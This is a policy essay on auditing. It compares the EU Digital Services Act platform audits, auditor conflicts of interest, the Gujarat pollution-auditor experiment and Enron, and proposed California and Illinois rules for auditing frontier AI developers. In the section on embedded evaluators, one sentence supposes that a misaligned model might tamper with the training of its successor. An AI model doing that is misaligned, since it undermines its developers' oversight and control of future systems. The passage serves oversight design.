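Daniel Holznagel read most of the first audit reports and wrote the most detailed critique of them, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). One of his main complaints is that auditors let companies define their own duties. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta had one. Meta defined a timely answer to a user's complaint as one given within 72 hours. It defined a frequent offender as someone with seven violations in a year, who would then be blocked for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and he found no passage where EY called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

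EY had been open about this. Its contract with Meta, annexed to the report, rules out opinions on legal interpretation, and its assurance statement leaves the definition of ambiguous terms to Meta. An accounting firm has some reason to be careful, since only a court can settle what "timely" means in the DSA. But an auditor who never interprets the law can only find out whether Meta did what Meta thinks the law requires. Holznagel gives an example. The DSA entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had pointed out that Facebook's and Instagram's version of this option did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention the problem.

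The Commission's own regulation is partly to blame. It directs auditors to define their criteria "on the basis of" information from the company, including its benchmarks. Under a recital, if a company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that auditors may use a company's metrics but not its interpretation of the law. The regulation permits this approach, because even a positive conclusion requires the auditor to find that the company complied with the duty itself. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too lax to satisfy the DSA should therefore conclude "negative", but the recital makes it easy to choose "positive with comments" instead.

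Auditors can set their own standards. To decide whether X's terms of service were written in plain language, FTI ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark. One second-round auditor judged the product rather than the paperwork. According to KPMG, it gave a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of a platform's infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

The Commission can also supply the missing standard. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting minors, under which, for example, just asking users their age is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: children under 13 getting onto the service and criminals recruiting minors. The guidelines gave companies and auditors a standard that the companies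 had not written themselves, which seems a better remedy than relying on each auditor's courage.

### Whether the assessment was any good

Strong evidence supports the complaint that auditors checked whether a risk assessment existed rather than how good it was. Albert, of the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly confirmed that a company had a documented process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that matched the DSA's formal requirements.

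The rule on new features is a good test because it resembles an AI developer's promise to assess a model before release. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when a launch requires a fresh risk assessment. They did not say whether any feature launched that year should have had one. To judge that, an auditor would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact". A company could follow the recommendation by writing a policy and training its staff, without finding out whether it had broken the law.

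Holznagel reaches a similar view of EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected YouTube's scores for the probability and severity of each risk, but the report does not make clear whether EY questioned the scores or made its own estimates. He is even more critical of how auditors treated algorithms. EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte used similar language. Auditors do need to explain that they haven't verified every line of code, but the chance that an algorithm might misbehave is a reason to test it, and recommendation algorithms are central to the risks the DSA addresses.

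Holznagel accepts that the duties are abstract, and KPMG attributes the many comments to the duties' "broad and subjective interpretation" and asks for more guidance. This is a fair point, since the law requires companies to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" without saying how to measure them. But the abstract duties do not explain why auditors skipped steps that the regulation specifies, such as comparing a risk before and after a countermeasure. In the second round, KPMG still found a gap between countermeasures and "measurable controls".

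ECNL, a European civil society organisation, reviewed the risk assessments from 2023 to 2025 in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) and considered them unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Auditors in the second round, by contrast, found 77% of the services compliant with the duty to assess risks, with or without comments. Both findings can be right, since the auditors judged compliance and ECNL judged usefulness, but a clean audit has little value if a useless assessment can comply with Article 34.

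X's newest assessment shows how this could happen. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. X acknowledges in the assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but, according to Scott and Jahangir, treats them mostly as content made elsewhere. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the assessment covers generative AI, but an auditor judging its substance would ask why it includes so little about Grok.

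### Different methods, different answers

Auditors also differed in how they tested and how much they disclosed about their methods. Only some second-round reports list the method used for each duty. Booking.com's auditor mostly examined outcomes directly. Zalando's auditor never found the controls strong enough to rely on, and in several cases reported having too little evidence to reach a conclusion. KPMG found that auditors had no consistent approach to the protection of minors.

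Some of this variation is appropriate, since the Commission's regulation requires auditors to adapt their methods to the service, the duty and the strength of the controls. The uneven disclosure is harder to defend, because the same regulation requires auditors to describe their tests and justify each sample. Without that information, readers can't tell whether one platform did better than another or just had a less strict auditor.

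The overall opinions are inconsistent too. KPMG reports that X received no negative conclusion on any duty in the second round, yet its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, under which an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position to X, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. Since 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, readers learn much more from the conclusions on individual duties.

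### Silence where the regulator is looking

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on systemic risk and minors, and KPMG reached none on six provisions for TikTok. The Commission was investigating both platforms on these points. The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised its members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. It argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

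The DSA lets an auditor report that it could not form an opinion if it explains why, but EY's explanation is weak. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work. EY lacked only the Commission's file, which a DSA auditor does not normally see. Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, so a careful auditor whose opinion was later contradicted would not necessarily have done anything wrong. Holznagel adds that an open investigation should count as a reason for doubt, which under the regulation calls for more testing.

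As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice, according to Albert. The Commission can investigate without an audit. It can demand information directly from an audit firm and fine the firm up to 1% of its turnover for misleading answers. The public loses more than the Commission does, because it gets no independent view of the duties that worried the regulator, possibly for years.

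### X, its two auditors and the Commission

X is the best case for comparing audits with enforcement, because one of its auditors, FTI, reached conclusions on its systemic-risk duties even though the Commission had opened formal proceedings in December 2023, partly over X's management of those risks. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative conclusion on Article 34 or 35.

According to FTI, X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. FTI could not confirm that X had kept, or ever created, the documents behind its assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting their reach. It counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have considered whether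 the policy created risks.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties. In its implementation report, it cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, it replaced FTI with BDO, which followed industry practice and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. AliExpress was the only other service of the original 19 to change auditors.

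Albert sees this as a sign that a company can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's motive is not on record, and the DSA requires companies to change auditors after ten years. Whatever the motive, readers learn less about X's handling of systemic risk from the second audit than from the first. No rule required BDO to reach its own conclusion on each of FTI's findings.

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including by keeping a public advertisement archive that lacked essential data. This was the first fine under the DSA. The investigation into systemic risk was still open, so the Commission had neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's most serious conclusions a year after they were published. To the audit's credit, it gave the public a reasoned finding long before the regulator did. But it had no visible consequence,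 and nobody outside the Commission knows whether investigators used it.

In other cases, there is even less to compare between the auditors' conclusions and the Commission's. The first auditors of AliExpress and TikTok reached no conclusion on the companies' systemic risk duties. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, and in November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA (European Commission, 2026). The gaps in the audits match the Commission's cases only because the auditors gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating.

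Auditors and the Commission also seem to focus on different problems. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission by January 2026, 15 of which had led to investigations. The requests most often concerned systemic risk, followed by recommendation algorithms. Relatively few concerned content moderation, where the auditors found most of their failures. Articles 13 and 14 of the Commission's regulation do not describe this division of labour, although it might be sensible for auditors to check routine duties so that the regulator can spend its time on the hard ones. Because of this difference in focus, a mostly positive audit is poor evidence that a platform is safe from enforcement.

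If the Commission finds that a company has breached its systemic risk duties, the company must draw up an action plan that includes a further independent audit of how it carries out the remedies. The plan must name the auditor and describe the method, and the Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient. The Commission therefore has influence over the scope and method of this audit, which it lacks in the yearly audits.

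### What carries over to AI developers

Audits in Illinois will probably follow the same pattern as the European ones. Auditors can easily check whether a developer published its transparency report on release day or reviewed its framework within the year, and some developers will fail these checks. When auditors judge whether a developer properly assessed the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon, they are likely to approve the process and recommend better documentation.

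Benchmarks could be a bigger problem under the Illinois Act than under the DSA. A European auditor who defers to Meta's definition of "timely" is arguably misreading the job, since the DSA sets a legal standard independent of Meta's view. Under the Illinois Act, the developer's own framework supplies most of the criteria, so deference is built into the law. One possible remedy is guidance like the European guidelines on minors. If a regulator or standards body published even non-binding guidance on, say, how hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous capability, developers who did less would have to explain why.

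Several European rules would transfer with little change. A law could require AI auditors to state their materiality threshold, attach their contract to the report and start each audit period where the last one ended. It could also require developers to respond to each recommendation within a month. Lawmakers could also state that an open investigation does not excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion, which the European rules leave unsaid. The Illinois Act does not address this either, so an auditor could argue that it need not reach a conclusion while the attorney general is investigating the developer.

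Other features depend on what platforms are like. Sampling suits a platform's millions of moderation decisions better than an AI developer's few releases. Campaigners checked whether Facebook's alternative feed stays switched on, as anyone with a phone can, but nobody outside an AI company can check how it uses an unreleased model. An auditor could conceivably compare harm before and after a countermeasure for scams or hate speech, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. The Commission can also inspect premises, demand explanations of algorithms and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so a weak audit matters less in Europe than in a state that relies on the audit for most of its information.

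The DSA will soon apply directly to an AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU, and the duties take effect at the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Under the Commission's timetable, the first audit must be completed within a year of that date and published in the spring of 2028. It will cover illegal content, minors and users' mental health, but not stolen model weights or secret internal use. The auditor will still have to decide how to test a service built on a large language model. For such systems, the Commission's regulation recommends examining the company's controls first and then choosing tests according to how robust those controls are.

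## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI will choose and pay the firm that audits ChatGPT under the DSA, and large developers will do the same under the Illinois Act. Most audits of companies work this way, which is reasonable because the company creates the risk, so it should pay for the check instead of the taxpayer. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company it checks has a reason to please that company. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", and lists conflicts of interest among the problems that California is now trying to address.

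### How leniency pays

The prospect of future fees can give an auditor a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $1 million a year, of which the firm keeps $200,000 as profit. If the firm hopes to keep the client for ten more years, it stands to earn about $2 million in profit. The auditor then finds that staff used a new model for months before anyone tested it. It can report a material deviation, or call the lapse minor and leave it out. If reporting the deviation would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it would cost the firm an average of 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000.

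Leniency can be expensive too if the truth comes out, because the firm may lose other clients or face a lawsuit. A purely self-interested firm would be honest only if

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > added chance of losing the client × future profit

If the chance of exposure were 5%, the loss would have to exceed $16 million for honesty to be the better business decision. These numbers are invented, but the chance of exposure may well be low in AI because outsiders see so little of what developers do.

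Most auditors are not this calculating, and many would report the untested model even if they lost the client, but the developer decides which of them to hire. If ten firms bid for the work and two are known to be relaxed about late tests, a developer that wants an easy audit can pick one of them. Lenient firms will therefore win more work even if every auditor is sincere. X's move from FTI to BDO after a harsh DSA audit would fit this pattern, although X's motive is unknown.

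An auditor who wants to keep a client can help that client without lying. Illinois lets the auditor judge which lapses matter, so the auditor could settle every close call in the client's favour and defend each decision separately.

Some AI evaluators refuse payment to avoid a financial conflict of interest, as Transluce does in its work at OpenAI. But they still need access to frontier models to do their work, and only a few companies can grant it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the prospect of future access can influence an evaluator's current findings, and that the field's independence standard doesn't address this. An unpaid evaluator may therefore fear losing a client nearly as much as a paid one does.

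### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested another system with the regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly moved about half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones.

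Under the experiment's new rules, the plant received a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians later repeated the auditor's measurements at some plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

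The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a median plant to about the 42nd percentile, a modest change for the average plant. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect, but other things may also have changed. Repeat measurements might have achieved most of the improvement even if plants had kept choosing their auditors, or they might have achieved little if auditors had still depended on the plants for next year's work.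 A legislature that copies only the central pool therefore can't count on the 80%.

The effect may be weaker in AI, for two reasons. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two readings. A second AI auditor can check whether a test took place before a launch, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether the test was hard enough. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors who could do much the same job, whereas a lottery among frontier AI auditors would have very few candidates. Still, the experiment undermines the common argument that professional pride is enough to keep auditors honest, because Gujarat's auditors were qualified and had a legal mandate, yet most violations were never reported to the regulator.

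### What Enron changed

Arthur Andersen is the standard counterexample to another defence of the usual arrangement, that an auditor sells its reputation and so would be foolish to ruin it for one client. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's worldwide revenue was around $9 billion, so it had far more to lose than Enron's fees. It lost nearly all of that business, and gave up auditing public companies after a 2002 conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned.

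One likely reason the threat of ruin didn't work is that individual partners make a firm's decisions, and a partner whose career rests on one large client has different incentives from the firm's. In the calculation above, the future profit goes largely to that partner, while the loss after exposure falls on thousands of colleagues.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, instead of managers, now hire them. An auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years, though the firm may stay. Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial post at the client. The Act also created the PCAOB, whose inspectors re-examine a selection of audits, which is the closest American accounting comes to Gujarat's repeat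 measurements.

### Remedies short of taking away the choice

Illinois's bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result impose little burden and are clearly right, but they stop only the crudest arrangements. An auditor's fee for 2028 may be fixed in advance while its contract for 2029 depends on what it wrote in 2028, so the bans leave the $800,000 in the example in place.

A ban on other business with the client keeps the auditor's financial stake from growing. A firm that also sells the developer $5 million of consulting has much more to protect than its audit profit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and that developers not own or govern them. The open letter has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

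OpenAI's recent choice of assessors shows how unclear an assessor's independence can be. One of the four, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is decent evidence of independence. But few evaluators could ignore the possibility of such an offer, and a ban on financial interests would not cover an offer that nobody has made yet.

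Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between jobs at developers and auditors, in either direction. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, maintains an independence standard called AEF-1 that several evaluators have used. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check does not cover people who recently left a developer, past consulting, or pending job offers. He adds that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

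The pending job offer seems the most serious of these gaps and the easiest to close. An evaluator negotiating a much higher salary with the company under review has a reason to judge it favorably. A rule could require the evaluator to disclose the job talks and leave the project. Long waiting periods for former employees are harder to justify. Many of the people who know how a frontier developer trains and tests its models learned it by working at one, so a two-year ban would exclude some of the best auditors along with the compromised ones.

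Rotation limits how much future business an auditor stands to lose. If the law lets the firm in the example stay only three more years, honesty costs it 0.4 × $600,000, or $240,000, instead of $800,000. The DSA's ten-year limit does little at first, since a new auditor still has nine years of fees ahead. A short limit has drawbacks too, as each new firm needs months to learn how the developer works, and there may not be enough firms to rotate. A fixed contract of, say, three years that the developer can't cancel would give similar protection by removing the yearly risk of dismissal, but this protection would weaken towards the end, when the auditor starts hoping for renewal.

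Legislators could also require developers to pay into a pool, from which a public body or a trust would pay the auditors. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its AI office, so there is a precedent for such a levy. The open letter calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they "will remain funded" after unflattering findings, and Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the auditee should be explored urgently. A pool prevents a developer from punishing an auditor by cutting or delaying its fee. But if the developer still chooses the auditor, the auditor still has a reason to please the developer so that it is chosen again.

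The incentive therefore disappears only if both who pays the auditor and who chooses the auditor change. Brundage and colleagues also suggest standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't look for an auditor who will accept a narrower job. Without such terms, a developer can influence the findings without influencing the auditor. In METR's assessment at OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run and with agreed access. OpenAI sensibly chose its largest run so far, but a less scrupulous company could choose its least risky one.

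### Evaluators assigned by the state

California is considering taking the choice of auditor away from developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the Governor of California on November 18, 2026, set out recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would put "state-assigned embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work within the company on a continuing basis, inside large frontier developers.

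AB 1 would amend SB 53 and widen its reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it lowers the size threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the figure the EU uses. The three existing state laws define a large developer by revenue above $500 million, whereas AB 1 would use spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would be exempt from the Illinois audit, however capable its models, but AB 1 would assign it an evaluator.

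| | Illinois annual audit | OpenAI's pilot assessments | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | OpenAI | The state |
| Who must accept one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody; OpenAI volunteered | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
| When the outsider looks | Once a year, from 2028 | For a set period, such as six weeks or four months | Continuously |
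| Main subject | Compliance with the law's framework section | Selected claims about models and safeguards | Risks from development to deployment |
| Status | Law | Agreements signed in November 2026 | Bill |

Besides introducing the evaluators, AB 1 would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before internal use and before release. The bill defines that risk more broadly than SB 53. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that the threshold would drop from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders that could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten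 Rules* (2026).

An embedded evaluator differs most clearly from an annual auditor in timing. In the earlier example of eleven models and ten tests, an Illinois auditor might find the missing test a year later. An embedded evaluator could notice it on the day staff got access, when someone could still run the test. Apollo Research points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might try to tamper with the training of its successor, and an audit report the following year would be of little use in preventing that.

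But an embedded evaluator can miss things that a yearly auditor would catch. Someone focused on October's training run may never check whether the safety committee met in February, and continuing oversight does not automatically produce a signed conclusion covering the whole year. The open letter calls embedding a complement to other oversight rather than a replacement. A developer in both states could well have an embedded evaluator and a yearly auditor, and the evaluator's notes would be good evidence for the auditor if the law allowed the two to talk.

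Assigning evaluators will not by itself make them effective. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 describes the evaluators' role as independent oversight but leaves out who would pay them and what they could see. The open letter proposes that evaluators have access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with staff. It would let developers redact findings only for a limited time and on a few grounds, such as security and customers' privacy.

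The voluntary pilots fall short of this in ways a statute could correct. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest, so readers would at least know something was missing. The limit on publication protects employees from careless quotation, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. An evaluator assigned by the state could report the same conversations to it.

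AB 1 is still a bill, and it can't advance until the legislature returns in January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, and Mowshowitz lists the Assembly's speaker as a co-author and several OpenAI employees among the supporters. Mowshowitz endorses the bill on the expectation that legislators will fix its technical problems, so the text will probably change. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it when AB 1 appeared.

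### Objections to a resident evaluator

Developers are likely to object most strongly on security grounds. Someone with the access of a senior employee could leak a model's weights or a way around its safeguards, and under AB 1 the developer would not have picked that person. The concern is legitimate, but a frontier developer already trusts many employees with sensitive systems, and a team of six adds little to that number. Evaluators can also work on company laptops, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and can examine a model closely without being able to copy it. An unrestricted veto would give the choice of evaluator back to the company, but a developer with a specific reason to distrust someone could present it to the state, which would then decide.

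Cost is a weaker objection. An evaluation team costing $3 million a year, in line with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for their third assurance level, would take up 3% of the research budget of a developer at AB 1's threshold and 0.03% of a $10 billion research budget. The supply of skilled people is a tighter limit than money. METR and Apollo have each placed six people at a single developer. At that rate, ten developers would need sixty people, some of whom would otherwise be doing safety research.

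The hardest problem is the capture that Lilian Edwards warned of, in which evaluators come to see things as the company does. The Enron case supports her warning, because Andersen kept staff permanently at Enron's headquarters and their closeness to the company did not improve their audits. Having the state assign evaluators removes their fear of dismissal, but they can still become friends with the company's staff or hope for a job there.

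*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that pays them and limits how long they may stay at one plant. AI evaluators, by contrast, mostly come from private organisations that, according to Bak-Coleman, share board members, hire from AI companies and depend on the same circle of wealthy donors. The head of one organisation in the AI Evaluator Forum, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

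Such ties don't prove that anyone's findings are biased. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, even while accepting its main conclusions, and people in a field this small are likely to have worked together. But because of these ties, a state can't secure independence just by drawing names from the existing circle. It could limit an evaluator's stay at one developer to a year or two, bar evaluators from taking a job there for a time afterwards, and place people from different organisations side by side, which the open letter also recommends. As in Gujarat, it could also have a second team repeat a random part of the first team's work. If that raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 25%, the loss needed to keep the self-interested auditor in the earlier example honest would fall from $16 million to $3.2 million.

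State officials can also choose badly. A governor friendly to the industry might assign lenient evaluators, and a hostile one might assign people determined to find fault. Drawing names at random from a list of qualified evaluators would protect against both, but an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for an expert on cyberattacks, so the state would need a separate draw for each field and enough qualified people in each. California has no such list yet, though Newsom signed a law in September to create a registry of AI auditors.

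## Licensing auditors and setting audit standards

A registry can establish who may audit AI systems, but two registered auditors may still disagree about what counts as a pass. Suppose a developer's framework promises "appropriate" testing for biological risk. One auditor finds that staff asked every model a standard set of questions before release, and concludes that the developer complied. Another thinks appropriate testing means giving biologists two weeks to try to get dangerous help from the model, and concludes that the developer did not comply. Both auditors are honest and read the same files, but they reach different conclusions because nobody gave them a common criterion.

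The international assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires an auditor's criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion is reliable if different auditors who apply it to the same facts reach reasonably consistent conclusions. A requirement for "appropriate testing" fails that condition. A requirement that biologists spend 80 hours testing each model with its safeguards switched off would meet it, though 80 hours might be far too few.

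Neutral audit criteria are hard to ensure for frontier AI because the company under audit writes most of them. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may presume that criteria set out in law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. Auditors can rely on this presumption for the deadlines in the Illinois Act, but much less for the promises in a developer's own framework. An accountant who follows standards like ISAE 3000 may have to tell a developer that a promise is too vague to audit, a step the Illinois Act itself does not require.

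Auditors also need to know both auditing and AI safety, and few people know both. *AI Assessments*, by the global accountancy body ACCA, argues that assessments must be more than checklists and that the people leading them need the right skills and ethics. ACCA has an interest in this argument because its members would like to do the work, but the point is sound.

### What existing standards let an auditor conclude

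ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system". A company needs policies, named people in charge, regular risk assessments, internal audits and a process for fixing problems. An outside certifier can check these and issue a certificate. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so a certificate is evidence of an organised company but provides little information about any particular model.

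ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for certifiers' competence and for how they conduct these audits. It makes certificates more comparable but adds no requirements for the company being audited.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups good practice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, calls it the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, but this overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. He also notes that the NIST framework is voluntary and that NIST is updating it.

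| Standard | Subject | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | How to carry out an assurance engagement on almost any matter | Whether a developer met criteria that come from somewhere else, with reasonable or limited assurance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Whether the management system meets the standard, within a stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a certifier is fit to issue certificates |
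| NIST framework | Voluntary practices for managing AI risk | Which practices a company follows; there is no pass mark |

None of these standards limits how much a model may help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, or specifies how thoroughly testers must look for such help. A company's management system could therefore be certified even if its safety committee set the threshold for extra safeguards far too high, as in the earlier example.

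Researchers are still working out audit methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of them, a rubric that grades both the process and its outcomes, and a report template. The rubric is a useful idea because it distinguishes a careful process from a good result. The prototype has had only early tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the case for turning it into a profession.

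### SB 813: recognition that nobody has to seek

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for recognition and the procedures for suspending or ending recognition.

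An applicant must show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An independent verification organization (IVO) may charge those companies market rates, but its payment may not depend on the result. It can lose recognition for misleading statements in its audit reports, poor record-keeping, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

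A recognised IVO must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance relevant to its independence. The first report is due no sooner than a year after recognition. These reports could be valuable because they would let outsiders compare what different IVOs count as an adequate test. But the law does not require an IVO to report what it found at any company.

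Auditors do not have to apply, and the law expressly does not require anyone who develops or uses AI to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The law sets a 2028 deadline for the agency's rules but no date for recognising the first IVO. The Illinois audit duty begins on the day those rules are due, so Illinois developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before California has recognised any.

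Earlier versions of the law would have offered stronger protection from lawsuits than the enacted one does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system certified by a private body chosen by the attorney general. Another version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the enacted law, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over such harm.

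Dropping the legal shield was wise, because a developer facing a billion-dollar claim would have paid heavily for a certificate from the most lenient body available. But the scheme is voluntary, and the shield was the main reason for developers to join. They may still want an IVO's report to show to customers, insurers or a jury.

The legislature also dropped a provision that would have addressed the disagreement between the two auditors over "appropriate" testing. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have set up a state commission to publish two sets of standards for assessing AI systems, one for minimum compliance with California law and a more demanding one to recognise systems that went well beyond it. Under the final text, the agency convenes working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI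 companies, to help identify standards and reports their findings to the legislature, so California will have criteria for auditors before it has standards for their audits.

### AB 1405: a registry with rules of conduct

The second law makes registration mandatory for auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that day only those listed on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law.

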